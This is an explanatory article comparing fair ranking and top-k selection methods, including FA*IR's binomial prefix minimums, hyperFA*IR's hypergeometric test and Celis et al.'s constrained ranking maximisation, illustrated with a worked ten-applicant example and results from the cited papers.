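# Fairness in ranking and top-k selection: constraint-based, causal and metric-based methods compared

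## Ranking, top-k selection and the three families of fair methods

Fair ranking is a branch of computer science that studies how to sort people by a score without putting some groups at an unjust disadvantage. Universities sort applicants by marks, recruitment websites sort profiles by relevance, and health-care programmes sort patients by predicted need. In each case, somebody acts on the people near the top of the list and ignores most of the rest. A group can make up half of the pool and still get none of the places. Nobody can tell from the list alone whether this is because its members are less suited to the places or because the score understates what they can do.

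Most proposed methods for changing such outcomes belong to one of three families. Constraint-based methods set minimums or maximums for how many people from each group are selected. Causal methods model how group membership affected the score and remove the part of that effect judged unfair. Metric-based methods define a numerical measure of unfairness and try to reduce it. All three families start from the same basic setup.

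### Scores, rankings and the first k places

The people being ranked are called candidates. Each has features, such as marks or years of experience, and one or more protected attributes, such as sex, race or disability. The ranking should be fair with respect to these protected attributes. Candidates who share a protected-attribute value associated with disadvantage form a protected group.

In score-based ranking, a person specifies the formula used to score candidates. *Fairness in Ranking, Part I* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), the standard survey of the field, gives the example of an admissions officer who adds up each applicant's school grades and two test marks and sorts by the total. Often only the first k places matter. Top-k selection chooses the k highest-scoring candidates as a set and ignores their order. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) points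 out that people are often chosen for job interviews this way, because the hiring decision then depends mainly on the interview. Order does matter if the admissions officer interviews applicants from the top and may run out of places, or if someone reads down a page of search results. Many methods therefore consider every prefix of a ranking, meaning the first j places for each j.

*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) defines a top-k set as any k candidates such that nobody outside the set outscores anybody inside it. When several candidates tie at the cut-off, more than one set fits this definition. These sets may contain different numbers of candidates from a protected group, so the tie-breaking rule can determine whether the selection counts as fair.

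When there is no formula for scoring candidates but there are records of how earlier candidates turned out, a developer can use learning to rank, which means training a model on such examples to order new candidates. The examples can be scores, pairs in which one candidate should rank above the other, or whole ordered lists. The developer splits them into two parts, adjusts the model to minimize its errors on the first, and checks its predictions on the second. The model then predicts a score for each new candidate, and a computer sorts the candidates by score as before.

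In *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, the second half of their survey, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich show how easily bias can enter during training. They randomly split eight invented applicants, and among the six in the training data, no woman scores higher than any man. A model trained on those six is likely to treat sex as a sign of quality and so rank a man whose true score is 6 above a woman whose true score is 8.

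### Ten applicants for four places

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Ten people apply for four places. Five belong to group A and five to group B, the protected group. Each applicant's score is the mean of a test mark and a coursework mark.

| Applicant | Test | Coursework | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 1 |
| A2 | 98 | 82 | 90 | 2 |
| A3 | 98 | 74 | 86 | 3 |
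| A4 | 90 | 74 | 82 | 4 |
| B1 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| A5 | 84 | 70 | 77 | 6 |
| B2 | 65 | 85 | 75 | 7 |
| B3 | 62 | 80 | 71 | 8 |
| B4 | 58 | 72 | 65 | 9 |
| B5 | 52 | 66 | 59 | 10 |

The plain top four are A1, A2, A3 and A4, with nobody from B. Group A averages 78 in coursework and group B averages 78.6, but in the test they average 94 and 61.4. The 16-point gap between their average overall scores, 86 against 70, therefore comes entirely from the test.

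The example also shows how ranking differs from classification, which gives each person a label such as "pass" or "fail". With a pass mark of 78, B1 passes regardless of who else applies. In the ranking, B1 misses selection by one place but would come third if A3 and A4 withdrew. A candidate's place in a ranking depends on the other candidates, and so does the fairness of the whole list.

This dependence limits what a score can do. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) consider a pool of two groups, each made up of equally good people. A fixed score for each person can then produce only two orders: the first group entirely ahead of the second, or the reverse. Which order is less unfair depends on how many people from each group are in the list, but the scores must be set before anyone knows that. Singh and colleagues prove that for a common family of unfairness measures,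 no scoring function reaches the best trade-off in every case, even with exact information about each person's quality and group. Adding random noise to the scores does not solve the problem. In their experiments, rearranging the list after scoring often came much closer to the best possible trade-offs.

### Utility and utility loss

Utility is the worth of a ranking to the decision-maker. The simplest definition adds up the scores of the selected candidates, which gives 95 + 90 + 86 + 82 = 353 for the plain top four. This treats the selection as a set. Where order matters, the usual practice is to multiply each score by a position discount first:

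discounted utility = sum over the first k places of score × 1/log₂(1 + position)

The discount is 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.43 for the fourth, because readers tend to pay most attention to the top of a list. The plain top four have a discounted utility of 95 + 56.8 + 43 + 35.3 = 230.1.

Learning to rank uses the same discount to measure a model's accuracy. The usual measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), is the discounted total of the model's ranking divided by that of the ideal ranking. A model that wrongly put B1 first, followed by A1, A2 and A3, would score 222.0 out of 230.1, or 0.96. A fairly large mistake about one person can therefore have little effect on NDCG.

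Utility loss is the share of the original ranking's utility that is lost in the fair ranking, or 1 − (utility of the fair ranking ÷ utility of the original). The next table shows the utility loss for the best selections with zero, one and two members of B. The last column shows the distance between B's share of the four places and its one-half share of the pool. With two members of B, the distance is zero. This is proportional representation, where a group's share of the selected candidates equals its share of the pool.

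| Selected | From B | Utility | Utility loss | Distance from B's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0 | 353 | 0% | 0.50 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1 | 1 | 351 | 0.6% | 0.25 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 2 | 340 | 3.7% | 0 |

Utility loss can also be calculated for each group separately, and Zehlike and colleagues note that an underrepresented group may then show a gain. Here, selecting two members of B lowers group A's part of the utility from 353 to 185 and raises B's from 0 to 155. Some researchers prefer to measure how much the order has changed. The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of candidates who have swapped their relative order. Moving B1 and B2 up to third and fourth place swaps five of the 45 pairs, since B1 passes A3 and A4, and B2 passes A3, A4 and A5.

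All these figures are calculated from the original score, so the utility loss measures how much fairness lowers the quality of the selection only if that score is accurate. If the test understates what members of B can do, then 340 is too low for the mixed selection, and the 3.7% loss could be a gain.

### The three families

A constraint-based method sets a minimum or maximum number of people from each group and maximises utility within those limits. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) gives a formal version. For each group, the user chooses two fractions, α and β, and the first k places must contain at least αk and at most βk of its members, with the lower limit rounded down and the upper one rounded up. If both fractions are one half, four places must contain exactly two people from each group, and five places must contain two or three. The best choice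 of four is then A1, A2, B1, B2. The user can also apply the limits to every prefix of the ranking. A1, A2, B1, B2 then breaks them because its first two places both go to A, but A1, B1, A2, B2 satisfies them. This stricter rule raises the loss of discounted utility from 2.6% to 3.2%.

*Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* (2024) gives the usual reason for such limits, which is that the data contain societal biases and the score reflects them. The method requires group labels and numerical limits but no account of how the biases arose, so whoever sets the limits has to justify them on other grounds.

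To apply a causal method, an analyst first draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, such as from group membership to the test mark and from the test mark to the score, and estimates from data how strong each effect is. The method then removes the effects judged unfair and ranks on the result. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) proposes ranking by counterfactual scores, which are the scores that, according to the causal model, people would have had as members of another group. For B1, this means estimating what the test mark of 70 would have been if the same person had belonged to A. No record contains that mark, so the answer can be only as good as the diagram and the estimated effects. The method sets no quota, so the four places might include nobody from B or several people, depending on the size of the estimated effect.

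Metric-based methods measure unfairness and either reduce it or trade it off against utility. Many of the measures use exposure, the attention a candidate can expect from users, which falls with position in the list. A typical measure is the difference in average exposure between two groups. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) applies this idea to only the first K places and adds the squared difference between the groups to the training loss.

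To illustrate the trade-off with the simpler measure in the table above, suppose the decision-maker maximises utility minus λ times the distance from B's share of the pool, where λ is a weight they choose. The plain top four then score 353 − 0.5λ, the selection with B1 scores 351 − 0.25λ, and the one with B1 and B2 scores 340. The plain selection scores highest when λ is below 8, the selection with B1 when λ is between 8 and 44, and the selection with both when λ is above 44. Choosing between a λ of 10 and a λ of 50 is a value judgement, and it plays the same role as choosing the minimum numbers in a constraint.

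The families overlap. Each is named for a method's starting point, and a real system may combine two of them. A rule that the distance must not exceed 0.25 is a limit on a measure, but for four places and this pool it is equivalent to the constraint "at least one and at most three members of B". Zehlike and colleagues state that fairness measures can serve both to assess a ranking and as a basis for constraints. Cai describes several research groups that used one approach or the other on the same task, finding new weights for a scoring formula to make its top k fair. Most of them imposed limits on group shares, while one defined and optimised a measure of the difference between shares in the selection and in the pool. A causal method can also pass its corrected scores to a constraint-based one.

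### How the standard survey sorts the methods

Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich describe each method by the structure of the groups, the type of bias, the objective of the correction and where the correction happens, rather than using these three families.

Methods differ in the group structure they can represent. Some handle one protected attribute with two values, while others handle several attributes or attributes with many values. The survey reports no known ranking method for continuous attributes such as age or degree of disability, a gap that *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) has since addressed. When there are several attributes, a selection can include each group but leave out people who belong to more than one. For example, if two White women and two Black men fill four places, half the places go to women and half to Black candidates, but none goes to a Black woman.

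The survey distinguishes three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from society and exists before any algorithm runs. Zehlike and colleagues cite a Brookings analysis of the mathematics section of the 2015 SAT, the American admissions test, in which Black test-takers averaged 428 out of a maximum of 800, Latino test-takers 457, White test-takers 534 and Asian test-takers 598. Many people attribute this disparity to inequalities early in life. Technical bias comes from the medium. Two equally good candidates cannot both be ranked first, and the one ranked second gets less attention. Emergent bias arises in use, for example when searchers trust the top results and click on them, which keeps those results at the top.

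The goal of a correction depends on how equality of opportunity is defined. On the formal view, the candidate who is best qualified at the time of the decision should win, and group membership should play no direct part. A stronger version adds that the test should not favour people for irrelevant reasons, as it does when only some families can pay for test preparation. On substantive views, equality of opportunity also depends on people's chances in life before or after the competition. One way to act on such a view is to rank each group separately and take the best from each list.

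Finally, the classification sorts methods by the stage at which they enforce fairness. They can correct the scores, the scoring formula or the finished ranking. In learning to rank, the corresponding stages are the training data, model training and the model's output. The classification barely covers the causal family. Zehlike and colleagues concentrate on associational measures, which compare outcomes between groups without modelling their causes, and include only one causal framework, from *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*. They omit the one in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018), a paper that had already criticised work on fair ranking for relying mainly on statistical parity between groups.

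### Two assumptions about the score

Part of the survey's account of objectives comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which distinguishes three spaces that discussions of scores tend to conflate. The construct space contains the qualities the decision-maker cares about, such as ability or diligence. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for them, such as a test mark. The decision space contains the outcomes. An algorithm has access only to the measurements, so any claim that its results are fair depends on an assumption about how the measurements relate to the qualities.

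One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that differences between people in the relevant quality appear nearly unchanged in the measurement. The opposite assumption, "we are all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities in the construct space, so a large gap between groups in the measurements must come from the measuring. In the example, the first assumption implies that A4, with 82, is slightly better than B1, with 80. Under the second, the two scores are not comparable, and B1, as the best of the five in B, probably belongs beside A1.

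The second assumption can also be read another way, which Friedler and colleagues treat as mathematically equivalent. On this reading, the groups may differ in ability today, for instance because of the schools near their homes, but the decision-maker refuses to hold that against anyone and treats the groups as equal. Evidence that the groups differ in ability would refute the first reading but not this one.

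When the data show a gap between groups, the two assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) observes. Both can still be false, since a biased test may widen a real difference. Further analysis of the data usually cannot establish which assumption, if either, is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates this with predictions of reoffending. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime, the groups' arrest records will differ even where their conduct does not, and nobody has measured that conduct directly.

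A method's fairness guarantee holds only under the assumption behind it, so it makes sense to examine the assumption before the algorithm. Friedler and colleagues prove that if what you see is what you get, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly will also treat people with similar qualities similarly. A sharp cut-off breaks even this guarantee, because it must separate some people who are almost alike, as the line between 82 and 80 does. They also prove that if we are all equal, methods that equalise the outcomes of groups do not discriminate. But if the groups do differ in the relevant quality, these methods disadvantage the abler group.

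Researchers have not adopted the two views equally. *Fairness in Ranking* (Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang, 2023), a tutorial that followed the same team's survey, lists seven of eight score-based methods under "we are all equal", including the causal one. The eighth works with either view. Of nine learning-to-rank methods, four fall under "what you see is what you get", one falls under "we are all equal", and one has a version for each. The other three let the user move between the views. Setting a low required share for the protected group keeps the ranking close to the original scores, while raising that share to the group's proportion of the pool treats the groups as if they were equal.

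## FA*IR: a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) is a constraint-based method that uses a statistical test to set a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix of a ranking. The user chooses a target proportion p for the protected group, and a ranking counts as fair if no prefix contains fewer protected candidates than chance could plausibly explain at that proportion. Exact proportions would make poor minimums because a single place cannot be split between groups. They also don't allow for chance. If a fair coin decided which of two groups got each place, the first three places would all go to the same group a quarter of the time.

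### A coin toss for every place

The test compares the ranking with an imaginary one built by tossing a weighted coin for each place. With probability p, the place goes to the best protected candidate still available. Otherwise it goes to the best remaining non-protected candidate. Zehlike and colleagues treat every ranking made this way as fair. The number of protected candidates in the first j places then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting x or fewer is:

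F(x; j, p) = sum over i from 0 to x of C(j, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(j − i)

Here C(j, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of j. A prefix with x protected candidates passes if F(x; j, p) is greater than the significance level α, which is 0.1 in the experiments. The minimum for that prefix is the smallest x that passes.

With p = 0.5, the probability that the first three places contain no protected candidate is 0.5³ = 0.125, which passes. For four places it is 0.0625, which fails, so the first four places must include at least one protected candidate. The same calculation gives the other minimums. The last column counts the members of group B in the plain ranking of the ten applicants.

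| Prefix | Probability of none | Of at most 1 | Of at most 2 | Minimum | Members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.109 | 0.344 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.227 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.145 | 2 | 3 |
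| 9 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 3 | 5 |

The plain ranking fails only at place 4.

### Merging two queues

FA\*IR is a re-ranking method, so it starts from scores that already exist. It works as follows:

1. Put the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, each in order of score.
2. Calculate the minimum for every prefix up to k.
3. At each place, check whether the ranking would fall short of the minimum without another protected candidate. If so, take the first person in the protected queue.
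4. Otherwise, compare the people at the front of the two queues and take the one with the higher score. A tie goes to the protected candidate.

In the example, A1, A2 and A3 take the first three places on their scores. The top four must include at least one member of B, so B1 goes ahead of A4. A4 and A5 follow by score, then B2 at place 7, where the minimum rises to two. The ranking becomes A1, A2, A3, B1, A4, A5, B2, B3, B4, B5. It differs from the score order only in the swap of A4 and B1, which reduces the utility of the top four by 0.6%.

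Zehlike and colleagues also measure each candidate's loss from re-ranking, which is the gap between their own score and the lowest score ranked above them, if that score is lower. A4 loses 2 points because B1, with a score of 80, is now ranked higher. The paper proves that, among all rankings that pass the test and keep each group in order of score, the algorithm's ranking minimizes the largest loss among people left out of the top k, and then the largest loss among people in it. The proof relies on the algorithm putting a protected candidate ahead of a higher-scoring person only when a minimum requires it.

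### Why the significance level needs correcting

At a significance level of 0.1, FA*IR can wrongly reject more than 10% of fair rankings, because it tests every prefix and each test is another chance to fail. With the minimums above, 6.3% of coin-toss rankings, which are fair by definition, fail at place 4. Another 3.1% fail for the first time at place 7, and another 3.5% at place 9. The test therefore rejects 12.9% of fair ten-place rankings, and this share rises with the length of the list.

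The remedy is to test each prefix at a lower significance level, so that the whole series of tests rejects 10% of fair rankings. The usual formula for independent tests would overcorrect because the prefixes overlap. Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the overall rejection rate for a given level and search for the level that brings it to 10%. For p = 0.5, the corrected level is 0.0207 when k is 100 and 0.0096 when k is 1,000.

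A lower significance level makes each test more lenient, which weakens the guarantee at the top of long lists. The first protected candidate must appear by place 4 without correction, by place 6 when k is 100, and by place 7 when k is 1,000. An employer who reads only six names may therefore see no protected candidate because the system ranked 1,000 people instead of 100.

The original correction did not work for very short rankings with a low p. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) fixed this by using the fact that only a limited number of tables of minimums are possible. The procedure calculates each table's exact rejection rate and searches for the one closest to α. For a full ranking of the ten applicants, the two nearest rates are 11.1%, where the minimum rises at places 4, 7 and 10, and 7.5%, where it rises at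 places 5, 8 and 10. The closer one is 11.1%, so B1 still moves up to fourth. Rounding matters in a pool this small, since a user who insisted on at most 10% would get the other table, and the plain ranking would pass unchanged.

### The original experiments

Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets and one they collected. With data from COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, the experiment ranked the people least likely to reoffend first, as if to choose candidates for a pardon. The German data contain credit ratings for 1,000 people, and the SAT data reproduce the scores of 1.6 million college applicants. The table shows the five settings in which the method noticeably changed the ranking.

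| Data and protected group | Share of pool | k | p | Share of plain top k | Share after re-ranking | NDCG | Largest drop in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 51.2% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| COMPAS, men | 80.7% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 73% | 77% | 1.000 | 161 |
| Credit, under 35 | 54.8% | 100 | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| Credit, under 25 | 14.9% | 100 | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
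| SAT, women | 53.1% | 1,500 | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

In the other five settings, the plain ranking already passed or needed almost no change. Three of these used profiles from XING, a German careers website. Women made up 10% of the first ten results for "economist" but 27% of the first forty, so a check on the whole list can miss an imbalance at the top.

NDCG barely changed in any setting. In the COMPAS experiment on race, it fell by 1.4%, although one person dropped 319 places. This figure is meaningful only if the original scores are accurate, and critics have accused COMPAS of racial bias.

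The researchers compared FA\*IR with a method by Feldman and colleagues that gives each protected candidate the score of the non-protected candidate at the same percentile. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, Feldman's method had a lower NDCG than FA\*IR, 0.978, and a larger maximum drop, 393 places. But it raised the share of African Americans to 51%, compared with 46% under FA\*IR, so part of FA\*IR's advantage came from changing the ranking less. On the SAT data, Feldman's method reached almost the same share of women as FA\*IR, 56%, with a smaller maximum drop of 241 places.

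### Several protected groups

Running the algorithm separately for each of several protected groups does not work. If two groups both have p = 0.3, each needs its first candidate by place 7, and nothing determines which group should get that place. If the two are merged into one group with p = 0.6, the group with higher scores can take all the places reserved for both.

*Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* replaces the coin with a die that has one side per group, weighted by the target proportions. The test computes the probability that the die gives every protected group at most as many places as it has in the ranking. Several combinations of group counts can pass. With two protected groups and a target of one third each, the first four places can contain two people from either group or one from each. The minimums therefore form a tree of permitted combinations instead of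 a single table.

When the tree branches, the algorithm takes the combination with the highest probability under the test. In the four-place case, one person from each group has a probability of 0.259, while two from the same group have a probability of 0.136. Choosing the branch with the best scores would bring back the problem that motivated the method, since bias may lower one protected group's scores more than another's. The method still compares scores across groups when no minimum applies, because it then takes the highest-scoring person from any queue.

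The experiments show that merging protected groups can hide the exclusion of one of them. Among 6,173 people in the COMPAS data, 57% were aged 25 to 45 and 22% were under 25. When the researchers merged these two groups and set p to their combined share, nobody under 25 reached the top 500. Separate targets brought people under 25 into the top 500, but the loss of NDCG rose from 0.1% to 3.5%. More ambitious targets lowered NDCG by 18% in a test that required a quarter of the top 300 to come from each of three groups that made up 2.8%, 1.2% and 13.4% of the pool.

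Groups in this method cannot overlap, so to protect combinations such as young Black women, the user must define each one as a separate group. Computing time rises quickly as groups are added. For six protected groups and 100 places, calculating the corrected tree took several weeks, although users can save the result and reuse it for any ranking with the same targets.

### Finite pools

Each random draw from a pool of applicants changes the odds for the next, unlike a coin toss. If three of the five members of B already have places, the next draw is less likely to produce another. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a ranking with a random shuffle of the actual candidates. In such a shuffle, the number of members of B in each prefix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement.

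For the ten applicants, the probability that the first three places contain nobody from B is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 0.083, whereas the coin-flip model gives 0.125. Since 0.083 is below an uncorrected significance level of 0.1, the test already fails at place 3, and B1 moves up to third. The two distributions are close when the selection is a small part of the pool, but start to diverge once it exceeds about 10% of the pool.

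This test needs a correction too. Dependencies between draws make an exact calculation difficult, so Cartier van Dissel and colleagues shuffle the candidates at random, about 1.5 million times for an error of 0.001, and record the most extreme prefix in each shuffle. A ranking's fairness score is the share of shuffles whose most extreme prefix is at least as unlikely as the ranking's own. In the ten-applicant example, the patterns can be counted by hand. Five As and five Bs can appear in 252 patterns, and 36 of them (14.3%) fail the uncorrected test. After correction, a ranking needs at least one B by place 4 and two by place 6, and only ten patterns fail. The plain ranking is one of the ten, so its fairness score is 4.0%. Re-ranking moves B1 to fourth and B2 to sixth.

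A random shuffle also has the same statistical properties whether it is read from the top or the bottom. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues prove that if the top k places pass a two-sided test, which checks for both too few and too many protected candidates, the remaining places pass as well. The coin-toss model lacks this property and can use up one group early, then fill the rest of the list with the other. This matters if people near the bottom are on a waiting list.

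They applied both models to three cohorts at a university that had expanded its intake of low-income students, ranking the students by grades:

- In a cohort of 56, where 58% came from poorer families, these students were underrepresented through most of the ranking, though not at the very top. The fairness score was 4.1%, and both models rejected the ranking at the 10% level.
- In a cohort where 32% came from poorer families, both models gave scores above 70% and found no problem.
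- In the remaining cohort, women were overrepresented, and all of them appeared in roughly the first 70% of places. The hypergeometric model gave a score of 1.7% and rejected the ranking, while the coin-toss model accepted it.

The test behind the women's result used only the order of men and women, so it cannot show whether the women had earned better grades or the grading had favoured them. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call the ranking unfair because they assume that group membership should not affect anyone's position. The test gives no evidence for this "we are all equal" assumption.

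Shuffling also ties the target to the group's share of the pool. To aim for a different share, the researchers give protected candidates extra weight in the draw. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the target is one half, each protected candidate gets a weight of 2.33, which gives both groups an equal chance in the first draw. Later draws drift back towards 30% as the pool runs down, whereas a coin with p = 0.5 gives both groups an equal chance at every position until one group is exhausted. The coin is still better when the pool is huge or its size is unknown, as in a web search.

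### Who sets p, and what a pass means

Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to already know that the original ranking is unjust, and to take p from a law or a voluntary commitment. Their 2017 examples were a US goal that 12% of federal agency workers have disabilities and a Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. If no such target exists, *Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* suggests using the group's share of the population. The choice of p can determine whether a ranking passes. In an example from *FairSearch* (2019), a software tool that includes the algorithm, the same list of job candidates passes with p = 0.3 but needs re-ranking with p = 0.5.

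Even a legal target changes meaning when it is used as p. The US goal is a share of the whole workforce, while the test only checks whether a shortfall could be due to chance. With p = 0.12 and no correction, a list of 18 people could include nobody with a disability and still pass.

A ranking can therefore pass with less than proportional representation. In the COMPAS experiment, a target of 50% produced a share of 46%, and the gap is wider in short lists. With p = 0.5, one protected candidate in four places is enough, which is half the target. This tolerance makes sense for a single list, because a fair process often produces such a result. But FA\*IR adds protected candidates only up to the minimum, so the shortfall recurs if the scores always favour the other group. If an employer draws up ten shortlists of four, each with one protected candidate, every list passes. Yet if a fair coin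 decided each place, the protected group would get ten or fewer of the 40 places only about once in 900 attempts. To guarantee two of every four places, the employer would have to set p at about 0.7 or use a fixed quota.

A higher p may also be necessary if the people reading the list are biased. *Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* cites online hiring experiments by Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, who found that guaranteed minimums raised the selection rates of underrepresented groups but did not fully offset employers' preferences. For a job such as helping people move house, where employers tend to prefer men, the paper suggests that a target of 60% women might be needed for women to receive half the clicks.

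## Constrained ranking maximisation: bounds for several groups at once

FA\*IR derives its minimums from a statistical test and needs groups that do not overlap. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) proposed a more general method. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each group in each prefix, on any basis, and an algorithm looks for the ranking with the highest utility within those limits. A candidate can belong to several groups at once, such as women and people under 25.

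### The formulation

Let x(i, s) be 1 if candidate i takes place s and 0 otherwise. Let W(i, s) be the worth of putting that candidate in that place, such as the score multiplied by the position discount. The aim is to maximise:

sum over all i and s of W(i, s) × x(i, s)

Every place goes to exactly one candidate, and nobody takes two places. For every group g and every prefix j, the ranking must also satisfy:

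L(j, g) ≤ number of members of g in the first j places ≤ U(j, g)

Most of the results assume that moving to a lower position or a worse candidate never increases W, and that ranking the better of two candidates higher never lowers the total. Discounted utility meets both conditions.

When at least two of the first four places must go to members of B, the selection from the ten applicants is A1, A2, B1, B2, with a utility of 340 and a loss of 3.7%.

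The limits apply to whole prefixes because limits on single places would still let one group take all the top places. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) shows this with limits of 50%. Half of one place rounds down to a minimum of zero and up to a maximum of one, so either group may take any single place. When the limits apply to prefixes, the first two places must include one person from each group.

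### Why one attribute is easy

If the groups do not overlap, the best ranking takes the members of each group in order of score, so the only choice left is how many to take from each group. Among the ten applicants, taking three members of B instead of two lowers the utility to 321, and taking four lowers it to 291.

Limits on many prefixes make the counting harder, but Celis and colleagues turn it into a minimum-cost flow problem, which involves sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each candidate is one unit of goods that travels along their group's chain and leaves it at their place in the ranking. The capacity of each link is the group's upper limit for that prefix. Costs are negative utilities, so the lowest-cost flow gives the best ranking. A large bonus for the first few units on each link enforces the lower limits. The computing time grows roughly in proportion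 to the number of candidates times the square of the number of places.

With upper limits only, a greedy algorithm is enough. It fills the places from the top, giving each to the most valuable remaining candidate who does not break a limit. If at most two members of A may be in the first four places, it takes A1 and A2, skips A3 and A4, and takes B1 and B2.

*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* explains that greedy choices work for disjoint groups because the permitted selections form a matroid. This means that if one permitted partial selection is larger than another, someone from the larger one can always join the smaller one without breaking a limit, so an early choice never makes it impossible to complete the selection. The same holds for suitable limits on nested groups, such as departments within faculties. The paper also proves that a greedy algorithm finds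 the permitted ranking with the fewest swapped pairs relative to the original, even with limits on several prefixes.

### Why overlapping groups are hard

When groups overlap, choosing the highest-scoring candidate first can make it impossible to fill the remaining places. Suppose a Black woman, a White woman and a Black man apply for two places, which can go to at most one woman and at most one Black candidate. If the Black woman has the highest score and takes the first place, she uses up both limits and nobody can take the second. The White woman and the Black man could have filled both places.

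Celis and colleagues prove that when candidates can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether a permitted ranking exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard: given a collection of three-item sets, find n sets that don't overlap. Each set becomes a candidate, and each item becomes a group that may have at most one member in the ranking. The candidates in any permitted ranking of length n then correspond to n sets that don't overlap. Deciding whether a ranking exists stays NP-hard even if the ranking may exceed every limit by some fixed factor.

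Celis and colleagues left open the case where each candidate belongs to two groups, such as one sex and one race. For top-k selection, where order does not matter, *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (2017) gives a fast exact algorithm for this case when utility is a sum of individual scores. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (2017) proves that a similar problem with two labels per candidate is NP-hard, but it allows more general rules, such as permitting zero or three women but not one or two. Top-k selection with ordinary minimums and maximums is therefore tractable for sex and race together, but adding age as a third attribute can make the problem hard.

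### Exact and approximate algorithms

For overlapping groups, Celis and colleagues give an exact algorithm that sorts candidates into types, one for each combination of groups. Within a type, higher-scoring candidates come first, so the algorithm only records how many candidates of each type a partial ranking contains. It finds the best ranking for each set of counts by extending shorter rankings. It handles both upper and lower limits, but the bound on its running time grows as the number of places raised to the number of types. With two sexes and three races there are six types, so doubling the length of the list multiplies this bound by about 64.

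Their approximate algorithm is much faster but handles only upper limits, and it needs enough suitable candidates for every place. It goes through all pairings of a candidate with a place, from highest to lowest worth, accepts each one that breaks no limit, and then fills any gaps. If each candidate belongs to at most Δ groups, accepting a pairing rules out at most Δ + 2 pairings from the best ranking: one for the same place, one for the same candidate and one for each of the candidate's groups. The result is therefore worth at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the maximum, or a quarter when the groups are based on sex and race. Filling the gaps can put up to twice the permitted number of people from a group into the ranking, so an upper limit of half the places has no effect, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. They expected better results in practice but ran no experiments.

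In *Optimal Fair Ranking* (2024), Parletta and Napoli report what they believe are the first numerical tests. They compared the exact algorithm with the simple greedy one on 3,251 chess players, grouped by sex and ethnicity, and 4,494 images of workers, grouped by sex or by occupation. Upper limits kept each group's share of every prefix close to its share of the pool. The greedy algorithm was at least 100 times faster for lists of 100 and about a million times faster on the full chess data. With 94 occupations as groups, the greedy algorithm found the best ranking in about 0.2 seconds, while the exact algorithm needed too much memory to run.

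The greedy algorithm's utility was also very close to the maximum when the groups overlapped, although no theorem guarantees this. The tests used two versions of the same chess dataset and included no lower limits.

### Unfairness within groups

Celis and colleagues developed their method with images and web pages in mind. They warned that limits can give two equally good items different chances of a high place, and that this needs further thought when the items are people. The survey by Stoyanovich and colleagues shows how this can happen. Twelve people apply for four places, with these scores:

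| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19, 18 | 16, 15 |
| Black | 11, 11 | 10, 9 |
| Asian | 7, 7 | 6, 3 |

Without constraints, the top four are all White and have a utility of 68. If the selection must include at least two men, two women and one person of each race, the best permitted one consists of the two White men, the Black woman with 10 and the Asian woman with 6, for a utility of 53. A White woman scoring 16 is left out, as are the highest-scoring Black and Asian applicants, who are men.

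This happens because a Black or Asian woman counts towards two minimums but takes only one place. Choosing one Black woman and one Asian woman leaves two places for the highest scorers in the pool, the White men. Passing over the best members of a low-scoring group also lowers the total score only slightly. Taking the Black woman with 10 instead of a Black man with 11 lowers it by one point. The unfairness therefore tends to fall on the groups that the limits are meant to help.

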